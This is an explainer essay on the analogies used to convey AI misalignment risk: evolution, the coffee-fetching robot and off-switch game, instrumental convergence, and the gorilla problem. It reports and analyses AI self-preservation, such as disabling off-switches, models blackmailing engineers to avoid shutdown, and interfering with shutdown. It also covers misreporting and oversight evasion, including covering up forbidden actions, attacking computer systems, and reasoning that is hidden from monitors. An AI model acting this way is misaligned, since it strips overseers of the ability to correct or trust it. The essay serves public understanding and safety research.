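The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the comparison is worthless as evidence. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) mainly argues against the idea that AI abilities will suddenly outpace the methods for keeping AI safe, but it also rejects the contraception argument for a related reason. The brain of a person born in 1990 started learning at birth, in a world that already had condoms and ice cream, so she isn't an ancient human who has moved to a new setting. In Pope's terms, ancient and modern people are different "training runs".

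He also points out that little of the learning happens through selection. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, which he considers conservative, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Selection then shifts the genes slightly, and the next brain starts over. AI training, by contrast, adjusts the model's own weights at every step.

One reply is that some people first encountered contraception as adults. The pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and many women who had grown up without it soon started taking it. They didn't need a new upbringing to want what it offered. But Pope can answer that these women's brains had learned from pleasure, pain and other people, and that nothing in their upbringing had trained them to maximize copies of their genes.

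People often use the analogy to estimate how much an AI model's behavior will change after release. Pope is right that the difference between ancient and modern human behavior can't show this. His objection is weaker against the analogy as an existence proof, since evolution selected for reproductive success and still produced minds that don't aim at it.

Pope wants to stop using evolution even as an illustration. He imagines carmakers studying a rival whose cars sometimes explode, then finding out that the rival uses landmines as hubcaps. Once the carmakers know the cause and know that their own cars don't share it, he argues, they have nothing to learn from the explosions. However, evolution and AI training do share a relevant cause, since both keep whatever scores well, regardless of why it does.

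### Is a child a better comparison?

Pope considers learning within one lifetime a much more informative comparison. A child tries ice cream, the reward circuits in her brain respond, and she looks for more. This example is hardly alarming, since it shows only that a learner repeats what earned a reward. The lesson for developers would be to avoid rewarding bad behavior, which may be difficult but is easy to understand. Upbringing is also a more hopeful comparison, because many children come to share many of their parents' values.

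Others think evolution is the closer match. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, notes that under certain assumptions the average change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness, the direction in which fitness rises fastest. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, calculates the corresponding direction for the training score. He therefore regards it as a far more efficient way of making the same kind of update, though he doesn't claim the match is perfect.

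Skeptics have asked whether comparing AI to evolution helps predict anything except disaster. A reply in the online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* offered several examples. One was that people who craft inputs to fool AI models usually beat those defending them, much as arms races are common in nature. The examples are suggestive, but such parallels are easier to find afterward than to predict.

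An explainer doesn't have to settle this, because upbringing can also produce the wrong goal. A girl whose parents praise her for good grades may come to love the subject, the grades or the praise, and her report card won't show which.

A child also has inherited social feelings that a model lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize this difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement. They argue that the human genome, which holds only about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, is too small to contain complete instructions for deceiving others. Making people real friends was a simple way for genes to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns in a model, so the model could learn to sound friendly without becoming friendly. They compare this to predicting what drunk people will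 say without getting drunk.

That argument is partly guesswork, as is much of what biologists say about the origins of friendship. But it means the analogy's best-known popularizers don't treat evolution and training as the same process, and they advise using narrow biological comparisons "with care".

### The missing concept

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he reviewed the book's argument, sees another important difference. Natural selection couldn't have made humans aim for genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model learns what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean from human writing, before developers train it to be helpful and honest. Carlsmith thinks this makes such concepts more likely to shape the model's goals.

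In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues had partly anticipated him by noting that machine learning seems to differ from evolution in one respect. Early humans could not discover DNA from what they saw and heard, so their genes would have had to supply a ready-made model of it.

The usual answer is that understanding an aim isn't enough to make someone adopt it. A biologist can know everything about genetic fitness and still use contraception. Her case illustrates the point well but doesn't fully answer Carlsmith, because selection had already built her drives before she learned about fitness. It doesn't show what would have happened if her ancestors had understood fitness all along and selection had acted on how much they cared about it.

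Carlsmith's objection is therefore a strong reason to expect AI training to come closer to its target than evolution did. But he still expects AIs built with current methods to have motives that are strange in important ways, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares because he thinks developers can aim for AIs that follow instructions safely and refuse to seize power. Such an AI could have some odd motives without causing a catastrophe.

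### Nobody supervised evolution

Developers can test a model, see that it has learned the wrong thing and retrain it, whereas evolution had no supervisor to notice the invention of the condom and step in. This may be the most important difference between the two cases, and an explainer should mention it before a listener does. Pope lists the lack of supervision among the conditions that an AI developer would have to recreate deliberately to repeat evolution's result.

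Supervision helps only where it reveals the problem. Researchers discovered the game-playing system's wrong goal only because they thought of moving the coin. Such a test is easy to think of in a simple game, but a general-purpose assistant is used in too many kinds of situations for anyone to test them all.

### Eight billion people

A listener may doubt that evolution missed its target, given the size of the human population. Humans have done extremely well at spreading their genes. Most people still want sex, and most parents love their children, so the old drives remain a fairly good proxy for reproductive success. Calling humanity an evolutionary failure would be an exaggeration.

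The analogy is about what people aim for, though. A man who wanted to spread his genes as widely as possible would donate sperm as often as he could, and very few men do. The gap between what people want and what would spread their genes also grew as people became more capable. In a country where women have 1.5 children on average, rather than the roughly 2.1 needed to keep the population steady, each generation is more than a quarter smaller than the last, apart from migration. This may not continue, since any inherited tendency to want more children will become more common. But selection could take many generations to correct this, and people may not have that long to correct a powerful AI.

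The population figure can even make the explanation clearer. For almost all of human history, an observer who counted descendants would have seen no sign of trouble. A trained system could also have an excellent record until it gains new ways of getting what it aims for.

### How listeners may trip

This story is hard to tell without saying that evolution "wanted" us to have children. Even Yudkowsky's older essay *Thou Art Godshatter* jokingly describes a design improvement "from the Evolution Fairy's perspective". A listener who takes such language literally may picture a wise planner whose wishes we have defied, or may object that evolution wants nothing and dismiss the comparison. The explainer can avoid both reactions by describing what happened: people with a sweet tooth left more children, so a sweet tooth became common.

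Some people reject evolution, often for religious reasons. An explanation of AI is a poor occasion to argue with them, and the coin example makes the same point without biology. Others accept evolution but may not like hearing that it produced their own desires. Masley (2026) argues in *The unlearned lessons of evolution* that creationism has become unfashionable while evolution's deeper implications remain "wildly unpopular".

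Listeners may take the contraception example to mean that people who use contraception are malfunctioning, or hear it as a religious argument against contraception. It may also hurt someone who can't have children. Using sweeteners as the example instead avoids these problems.

The audience may also side with the system that escaped its training, because humans stand for the AI in this story and most of us are glad to have contraception. The explainer should point out that nobody lost anything when people stopped maximizing their genetic fitness, but people who depend on an AI may lose a great deal if it stops doing what its developers intended.

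Nobody appears to have measured how often listeners make these mistakes, or whether the evolution story helps them understand misalignment at all. The advice here rests on how the story works and on what its tellers and critics have written. A version that avoids most of the trouble might run like this:

For thousands of generations, people who liked sweet food ate more fruit and honey, and more of their children survived, which is why most of us have a sweet tooth. But liking sweetness isn't the same as wanting energy, and we now make sweeteners that taste like sugar but provide almost no energy. Companies train AI by strengthening whatever scores well, so an AI can also end up aiming for something that merely went along with a good score. Unlike evolution, a company can check its work and try again, but it will only catch the problem if it checks in the right places.

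### What happens when developers do check

Experiments on AI models are better evidence than any story about ancestors, and their results are mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a failure Anthropic had found in its own models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests on average.

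The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which lowered its rate of misbehavior on the test only to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of those lowered it to about 1 percent. But training on cases so close to the test didn't reduce misbehavior on separate audits. The model had learned something that worked on the test but had little effect elsewhere, which is the kind of failure the evolution story describes.

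Another approach did carry over to other situations. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which an AI gives thoughtful advice to a person facing an ethical dilemma. The AI itself faces no temptation and takes no action. This training matched the best result on the tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. Evolution has no counterpart to researchers who notice that their first fix was too narrow and find a better one.

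*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that went through identical alignment training but ended up with different values, because they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. So the alignment training alone didn't determine what the models learned. Developers can also influence the outcome by choosing the earlier documents.

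AI systems can do some of this corrective work themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

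Lindsey's account from inside Anthropic in December 2026 was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier success, since one method can generalize well even if many others don't. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

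Checking for misalignment may be getting harder. Developers often do it by reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. His team is working on methods that examine the network's internal activity instead.

Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's lead author, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

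## The coffee-fetching robot and the off-switch

The coffee-fetching robot is famous because of a line by Stuart Russell. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017), he told the audience that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He asked them to remember this if nothing else, and to repeat it three times a day.

The task alone gives the robot a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose its only goal is to deliver the coffee, and there is a 1 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Suppose also that it can disable the switch without hindering the delivery, and that nothing else can go wrong. Disabling the switch then raises its chance of success from 99 percent to 100 percent. A robot that picks the plan most likely to succeed will disable the switch, even if it has no wish to live or fear of death.

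The argument depends on some assumptions. The robot has to foresee that somebody may switch it off, and it needs a safe way to prevent that. If tampering with the switch carried a 5 percent chance of alarming someone who then cut the power, and leaving it alone gave the robot a 99 percent chance of success, the robot would do better to leave it alone. It also can't have another goal that outweighs the coffee, such as doing what people ask. Most replies from listeners deny one of these assumptions.

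In Russell's version, the robot disables its off-switch and then also tasers the other customers in Starbucks in case they get in its way. The tasers got a laugh, but they add a second claim, that the order left out everything else people care about. Russell made that point separately in an interview excerpted in GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, saying that someone who asks a person for coffee doesn't mean it to become that person's life's mission. An explainer who needs only the claim about shutdown should leave out the tasers, because listeners may remember a violent robot and forget why it acted that way.

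### From coffee to almost any goal

The coffee robot is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with different goals would tend to resist shutdown and acquire resources. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of this claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which he presented at a conference in 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. He called these tendencies drives, and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

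Omohundro used a chess-playing robot as his example because it seems harmless. He told the conference that such a robot, unless designed very carefully, would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources, according to the transcript in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). Being turned off would stop it from playing chess, and more computing power would help it play better.

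Bostrom gave the thesis its name in 2012 and stated it more cautiously. He claimed that some intermediate goals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His argument about survival applies to goals that extend some way into the future. He also pointed out that a program that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to protect any one copy. Omohundro allowed exceptions too, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off.

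Philosophers still dispute parts of the list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* rejects the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals, arguing that dropping a goal is not a failure to take a necessary step toward a goal the agent has. This objection doesn't apply to the coffee robot because the robot never considers changing its goal.

The coffee robot doesn't show why a system would gather resources, since fetching one cup takes very few. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, suggested a better example: a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. A listener may well point out that mathematicians got their proof in November 2026 with the help of AI, and that it didn't take over the Earth's resources. Under the thesis, though, a system has a reason to seize resources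 only if it needs more than it has and could get away with taking them.

### "We can always unplug it"

When nervous onlookers ask about safety, roboticists often answer that they can always unplug the robot, according to a passage by Omohundro in Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014). They are right about any robot that fetches coffee today, and an explainer should agree at once. But the story is about a robot that can see someone reaching for the plug and act to prevent it.

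Some listeners will object that this makes the robot all-powerful. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that a superintelligence either is effectively omnipotent, in which case no clever design will control it, or has a "boring old 'off' switch" that works when a human pushes it. Another reader replied that there are cases in between, such as people, who can be stopped but not as easily as pressing a button. A third reader thought that an AI clever enough to manipulate the people guarding its switch would also know about armies and nuclear weapons, and would conclude that cooperating was the best way to stay on.

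The third reader has a good point, but it offers limited comfort. A robot that cooperates for this reason will do so only while people are strong enough to make resistance a bad bet, as when tampering with the switch carried a 5 percent risk. Hot Air's conclusion that the more logical a robot is, the more likely it is to "fight you to the death" is wrong for the same reason, since a logical robot would fight only if fighting improved its chances. So "just unplug it" is a claim about how capable the system is, which the coffee story can't settle.

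### "Why would it care?"

This reply usually comes from people who think the story gives the robot an animal's instincts. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* objects that instrumental convergence relies too heavily on an analogy between AI and evolved organisms. It argues that properly designed AI systems have conditional goals under outside control, so they need not develop an ambition to survive.

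The robot doesn't have to care about surviving, as Bostrom was careful to say. Designers could build an agent that places no value on its own survival, and it would still have a reason to stay on whenever that helped with something it did value. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. Explainers should avoid "survival instinct" for the same reason. (Whether a program can "want" even the coffee is a separate question.)

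A simple way to make this clear is to describe what happens after the robot delivers the coffee. It no longer has a reason to stay on, so anybody can switch it off, whereas an animal that has just eaten still runs from danger. If the task is open-ended, such as keeping the whole office supplied with coffee, the robot always has a reason to stay on.

By writing "properly designed," Human Progress also concedes that a system needs the right design to accept shutdown, so people would have to know what that design is and use it.

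A more technical version of the objection applies to Omohundro's chess example. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches. More computing power will never lead it to consider guarding its plug, because that isn't a chess move. This is right about ordinary chess programs, and it is a good reason to prefer the coffee robot, which has to plan a route through a building with people in it and so can take into account that someone might switch it off on the way.

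In later tests, some language models interfered with a shutdown while working on a task. Their instructions conflicted, however, which may explain the behavior better than any reasoning about staying on.

### "Give it a rule to accept shutdown"

Chris Anderson, who runs TED, suggested to Russell on stage that the machine could be hardwired with a single law, that it must comply if any human ever tries to switch it off. Russell called this a terrible idea. He gave the example of a self-driving car taking your five-year-old to preschool, and asked whether you would want the child to be able to switch off the car while it's driving along.

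That is a good answer to "any human", but Anderson could easily have changed his rule to "any authorized adult". A reader of Astral Codex Ten proposed something stronger, an AI that always ranks staying easy to switch off above its task. The same reader saw that if the rule says certain people must always be able to reach the switch, the AI could obey it by leaving them in the room and tampering with their minds so that they never want to press it. The AI would have a reason to look for such gaps in the rule, because staying on would still help it complete the task.

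Another approach is to reward the robot for being off. If finishing the task is worth 10 points to it and being off is worth 0, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch. If being off is worth 15, it has a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by behaving badly. It has no preference only if being off is worth exactly 10, and the right number changes whenever the task becomes easier or harder. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier work by Soares and others that had this problem and could, at best, make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off.

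The listener's suggestion is still reasonable. Developers can train a language model to accept shutdown, and the model may well understand what they mean, including that drugging the operators doesn't count as compliance. But this acceptance, like any trained behavior, may not hold in new situations.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues looked for a robot with its own reason to leave its off-switch alone. Like the robot Russell imagined at Midas's court, theirs aims to benefit a person without being sure what she wants. It can act at once without consulting her, tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which the researchers score as 0.

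Suppose the robot, on its way to the coffee machine, considers throwing out a pile of papers on her desk. It estimates an 80 percent chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 to her. Otherwise they include something she needs, and throwing them out is worth −20.

- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- If it waits and she always decides correctly, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

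The difference of 4 is the loss she prevents by pressing the switch. Since the robot aims to benefit her, it does better by letting her keep control of the switch. A robot certain that the papers were rubbish would expect 10 whether or not it asked, so it would gain nothing by waiting.

People also make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, regardless of what the papers are, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e*, or 8 − 12*e*. That falls below 4 once *e* is more than one third. If she pressed the switch at random, half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and her choice would give the robot no information about the papers.

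The robot's confidence makes a large difference to how much human error it will put up with:

| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a reliable person | Asking stops paying if she errs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% of the time |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | about 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | about 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

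(In the first row, the robot's best alternative to asking is to switch itself off, which is worth 0.)

A flat error rate simplifies the model used by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who assumed that people err less when more is at stake. If she wrongly saved the rubbish 27 percent of the time but wrongly let the robot throw out papers she needed only 12 percent of the time, waiting would be worth about 5.4, still better than acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) described the original assumptions as usually unrealistic, so it extended the results to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

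The child in the self-driving car belongs at the bottom of the table. The car is nearly certain that it should drive safely to the school, and its passenger is a very poor judge, so it shouldn't offer her the switch. At the other extreme, designers can't make a robot safe just by making it as unsure as possible, because it would be useless if it couldn't work out which plan to propose.

The game's lesson for a lay audience is that a machine that might be wrong about what you want has a reason to let you stop it. But the game has weaknesses that an explainer should know about. In the model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other ways to learn might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Uncertainty about the wrong thing doesn't help either. Astral Codex Ten's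 *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) summarizes an objection from MIRI as a joke about an AI that is trying to satisfy human preferences. The AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color, and is unsure only about the color.

The largest gap in the off-switch game is its assumption that the robot already aims to benefit people. Developers may not know how to give a robot that aim, which is the problem Soares saw in Russell's remedy for Midas. If training has produced a robot that cares only about coffee, it learns nothing useful from a person reaching for the switch, and the game gives it no reason to wait.

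### LeCun and Russell in 2019

The best-known public argument about the coffee robot took place on Facebook, after Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. They argued that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do", and that animals have survival instincts because of natural selection, which AI systems never went through.

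Russell replied with the coffee robot in the thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his toy problem, the robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best solution includes pressing the button, however small the risk of shutdown, and the robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to do so. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

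LeCun said that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared safeguards to the brakes engineers fit to cars, which would kill people without them. He said designers could put safeguards in the objective, add more when something went wrong, and build specialized machines to stop any that still misbehaved. Zador added that attacking people would be risky for a robot that wasn't omnipotent, since they would fight back, and that an omnipotent robot could put a force field around its off-switch instead.

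Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, as an example of people correcting an objective. In his best reply, Russell asked why it had stopped. He wrote that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which is what LeCun had said nobody would be stupid enough to do.

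The example supports both men, since Facebook chose a bad objective and then changed it. LeCun thought societies had always handled bad incentives this way, through laws and revisions, and that machines would be easier to correct than people because engineers can alter them directly. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who tried to mediate, worried that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not.

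Russell was right about the inference, and neither opponent found a mistake in it. As LeCun pointed out, it doesn't show that anyone will build such a robot. But his comparison with brakes is too reassuring. A car has no goal that its brakes interfere with, so it has no reason to disable them, and engineers have long known how to make good brakes. His 2019 argument that essentially no AI system was autonomous is also out of date, since companies now sell agents that work through long tasks by themselves. It remains uncertain how closely these agents resemble Russell's toy robot, which maximizes only one fixed reward.

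An explainer probably shouldn't send a beginner to the thread. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* judges that the thread changed few minds and may disorient a newcomer.

### The term is obscure even among specialists

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. Only 21 percent said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 percent (70 percent of the academics) had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The paper's abstract says that only 21 percent "had heard of" the term. This overstates the ignorance, because the 21 percent excludes people who had only heard of the term or knew a little about it.

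More people accept the idea than know its name. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. The wording fits both the coffee argument and something closer to an instinct, so some respondents may have had one in mind and some the other. Thirty-five percent agreed with the reply about unplugging, worded as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

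Experts who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but it may also be that people who already worry about AI read about it, and the correlation fits both explanations. Participants' views hardly changed when Field had them read a short passage about AI. The sample is also small. About one in ten of the people he invited took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

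If most AI experts don't know the term, a lay audience won't either, but they don't need it to understand the idea. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood why a chess robot should avoid being turned off, and could explain it to his friends. Adults at his lectures, however, had stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence.

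## Gorillas, ants and Neanderthals

The coffee-fetching robot has a reason to resist shutdown, but the story doesn't show that a machine could succeed. To make that believable, explainers often turn to animals, because everyone knows of creatures whose lives depend on human choices.

Stuart Russell calls his version the gorilla problem. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he points out that the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human line about ten million years ago. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their future now depends on what people allow. Russell asks whether humans could stay in charge of their own affairs in a world with much more intelligent machines.

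The physicist Stephen Hawking used ants to answer a teacher whose AI classes always ended up having "The Terminator Conversation" (Tegmark, 2015, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project doesn't hate ants, but will still flood an anthill that lies in the project's area. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, Tegmark tells the same story but first asks the interviewer whether they would stomp on an ant on the sidewalk for fun. The interviewer says no, which rules out cruelty as the motive before the dam comes up, and other explainers could start with the same question.

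Neanderthals are a useful example because they were nearly our equals. They made tools, used fire and had brains about as large as ours, but they disappeared roughly 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory. This could have happened without a war. A population of 10,000 that shrinks by 2 percent each generation is down to 100 after about 5,700 years. Researchers still disagree about how much competition, climate, small populations and interbreeding each contributed, so the Neanderthals are poor evidence that the cleverer side wins.

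A fourth comparison is about whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. Unlike gorillas, ants and Neanderthals, these imaginary orangutans have a choice, as people do about AI.

### The second-species argument

The reasoning behind these comparisons is known as the second-species argument. The research group AI Impacts sets it out in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), roughly as follows:

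1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. So if another "species" surpasses humans in those abilities, people will no longer decide how the future goes, and most of what would have made it good will be lost.
3. AI will surpass humans in those abilities.

The second step of the argument is that humans will lose control and the future will lose most of its value. The gorilla comparison supports only the prediction about control. Whether the future would then be bad depends on what the AI does with its power.

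Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise, that advanced AIs would be like a second species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) fills in the missing steps, arguing that the AIs would pursue large, long-term goals of their own and that these goals would by default conflict with what people want. Both claims need evidence that the comparison with gorillas can't provide.

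An explainer can defend a more modest version:

1. People control what happens to gorillas because people are much better at planning, inventing and working together.
2. AI systems may become much better than people at these things.
3. If they do, what happens to people could depend on what AI systems do.

### Gorillas did not build us

The most important difference between the two cases favors humans, because they can shape AI models and gorillas could not shape early humans. Developers choose what the models will be like, test them, keep the gentle ones and train them on human writing. Carlsmith makes a similar concession about comparing AI to arriving aliens, noting that "we get to build the aliens in question".

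The usual reply is that people can build a system and still not get it to do what they intend, as happened with the game-playing system that ran past its coin. But a skeptic can fairly say that the support for this reply comes from the game-playing system, not from the gorilla comparison. The comparison describes what might happen if developers failed, but it can't show how likely they are to fail.

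### Brains alone did not do it

A person alone in a forest with no tools is no match for a gorilla. Humans have had roughly the same brains for most of their 300,000 years, but 10,000 years ago there were only a few million of them, and gorillas had little to fear. That changed as people farmed, wrote things down and built on what others had learned. One of AI Impacts' counterarguments is that human dominance may come from culture and communication rather than individual intelligence. It also notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but haven't obviously dominated them, and that calculators are better than people at arithmetic but have no power over them.

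The objection is right about history, which is why the modest version mentions working together, but it isn't very reassuring about AI. A company can run many thousands of copies of one model. The copies can exchange messages much faster than people can talk, and each one starts with what the model learned from a vast amount of human writing. Together they are more like a large, fast-growing organization than a lone genius. The elephant lacks the abilities that matter here, such as draining a marsh or spraying a field, which let people decide the fate of a great many moths.

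People also question how software would get anything done in the physical world. Warrier (2026), in *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'*, quotes the objection that "a long set of decisions" lies between an AI's output and any real effect. This is a good reason to reject scenarios in which an AI becomes powerful as soon as it becomes clever. The objection is weaker if people hand those decisions to AI systems one at a time because the systems make them faster and more cheaply.

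### We look after gorillas now

According to Shah in *Can We Really Control AI?*, mountain gorillas nearly died out in the 1980s, and conservation has since brought their numbers back to around 1,000. A hopeful listener may conclude from this that a superior intelligence learns to care for weaker creatures.

Some people did learn to, while others kept setting snares. The gorillas survived because enough people wanted them to, and the gorillas had no say in it. The recovery therefore supports the claim about control as well as the decline does, and it shows that losing control need not mean extinction. An explainer should mention the recovery before a listener does.

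*Superintelligence* opens with Bostrom's fable about sparrows who plan to raise an owl as their servant. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* replies that species can live together in many other ways, including mutualism, in which each provides something the other needs. Mountain gorillas arguably have such an arrangement with people, since tourists pay large sums to see them. It is harder to name anything people could offer a far more capable AI that it couldn't get more easily without them. But the reply is right that one fable doesn't settle which relationship is most likely.

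### Being able to is not wanting to

In the online session where Hawking talked about ants, a biologist objected that species compete because billions of years of selection shaped them to reproduce and spread. The biologist asked why an AI, which has no such history, would be "interested" in taking over. Hawking agreed that an AI could in principle have any goals, but cited Omohundro's argument that survival and resources help with almost any goal.

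Hawking's answer is reasonable, but it doesn't rely on the animal comparison. Comparisons with gorillas, ants or Neanderthals don't show what an AI would pursue. Humans threatened gorillas because they wanted farmland, meat and timber, and an AI might want none of these. Anyone who uses a species comparison therefore needs a second illustration to explain goals, such as the coin or the taste for sweeteners.

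In his article, Shah retells the gorilla problem, then asks whether we can control AI and answers "Not really." The analogy makes this a sensible question, but it isn't enough to settle the answer.

### Hatred, rivalry and insult

Some listeners conclude that AI will hate us. The ant analogy is the best way to correct this, because nobody believes that dam builders hate ants, but headlines can bring the misconception back. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. The headline's wording, that AI may come to "want to get rid of people", sounds like loathing. But Hinton described an AI that has to reduce carbon dioxide and works out that fewer people would help. He added that a really smart AI would realize this wasn't what anyone meant, so his main worry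 was that today's systems care about achieving their goals and not about our well-being.

Other listeners picture a rival species. The word "species" encourages this, and so does Hinton's phrase "alien beings", used in the headline *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) quotes him on learning to "share the planet" with a superintelligent AI. AI Impacts quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicting that two species who both want to be dominant will come into conflict. A listener who takes this literally will expect AIs to breed, fear death and stick together against humans. None of that is part of the argument, and different AI systems might have quite different goals. The simplest fix is to say "a more capable system" instead of "species".

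The comparison can also sound like an insult. In his answer, Hawking asked people not to put humanity in the position of the ants. In the headline of The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, this became "humans will be like ants". Someone who sees only the headline may think Hawking considered people worthless. Comparisons with apes need particular care because racists have long used them against Black people and others. An explainer should say "all of us", and should never let one group of people stand for the apes and another for the humans. There seem to be no figures on how often audiences take offense.

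### Rewriting the orangutan

AI Impacts also published an illustrated list of arguments for lay readers, which pairs the second-species argument with a photograph of an orangutan. The caption begins, "An orangutan uses a stick to control juice". AI Impacts then notes that humans use tools, structures and coordination to control the orangutan, and asks whether orangutans, given the choice, should have felt safe inventing humans. The argument got a middling score when the group polled readers.

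One critic called it one of the strangest passages they had ever read. They saw no reason for a reader to care that an orangutan can use a tool, and thought only insiders use "control" in this way. They also found the question about inventing humans needlessly abstract. In their replacement, they write that chimpanzees are stronger than people, but we can destroy their habitats and put them in zoos. They end by asking whether chimps are better off because a more intelligent species exists.

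The new version is much easier to read, but its question loses something. As a reader of the critique pointed out, asking about *inventing* humans makes people think about what we ourselves are doing with AI. Another reader gave the obvious retort, that orangutans did not invent humans. The critic's question also invites an argument about zoos, and the replacement credits human power to intelligence alone. Here is a version that tries to keep the choice without the strange hypothetical:

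> Orangutans are much stronger than we are, but people decide whether they have a forest to live in, because people can plan together, build machines and pass on what they learn. We cleared a lot of that forest to grow palm oil, and hardly anyone did it out of dislike for orangutans. Companies are now trying to build AI that is better than us at planning, building and learning. If they succeed, what happens to us could depend on what the AI is aiming for. Unlike orangutans, who had no say in what people would be like, we still have a say in what AI will be like.

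### Hinton's tiger cub and his mother and baby

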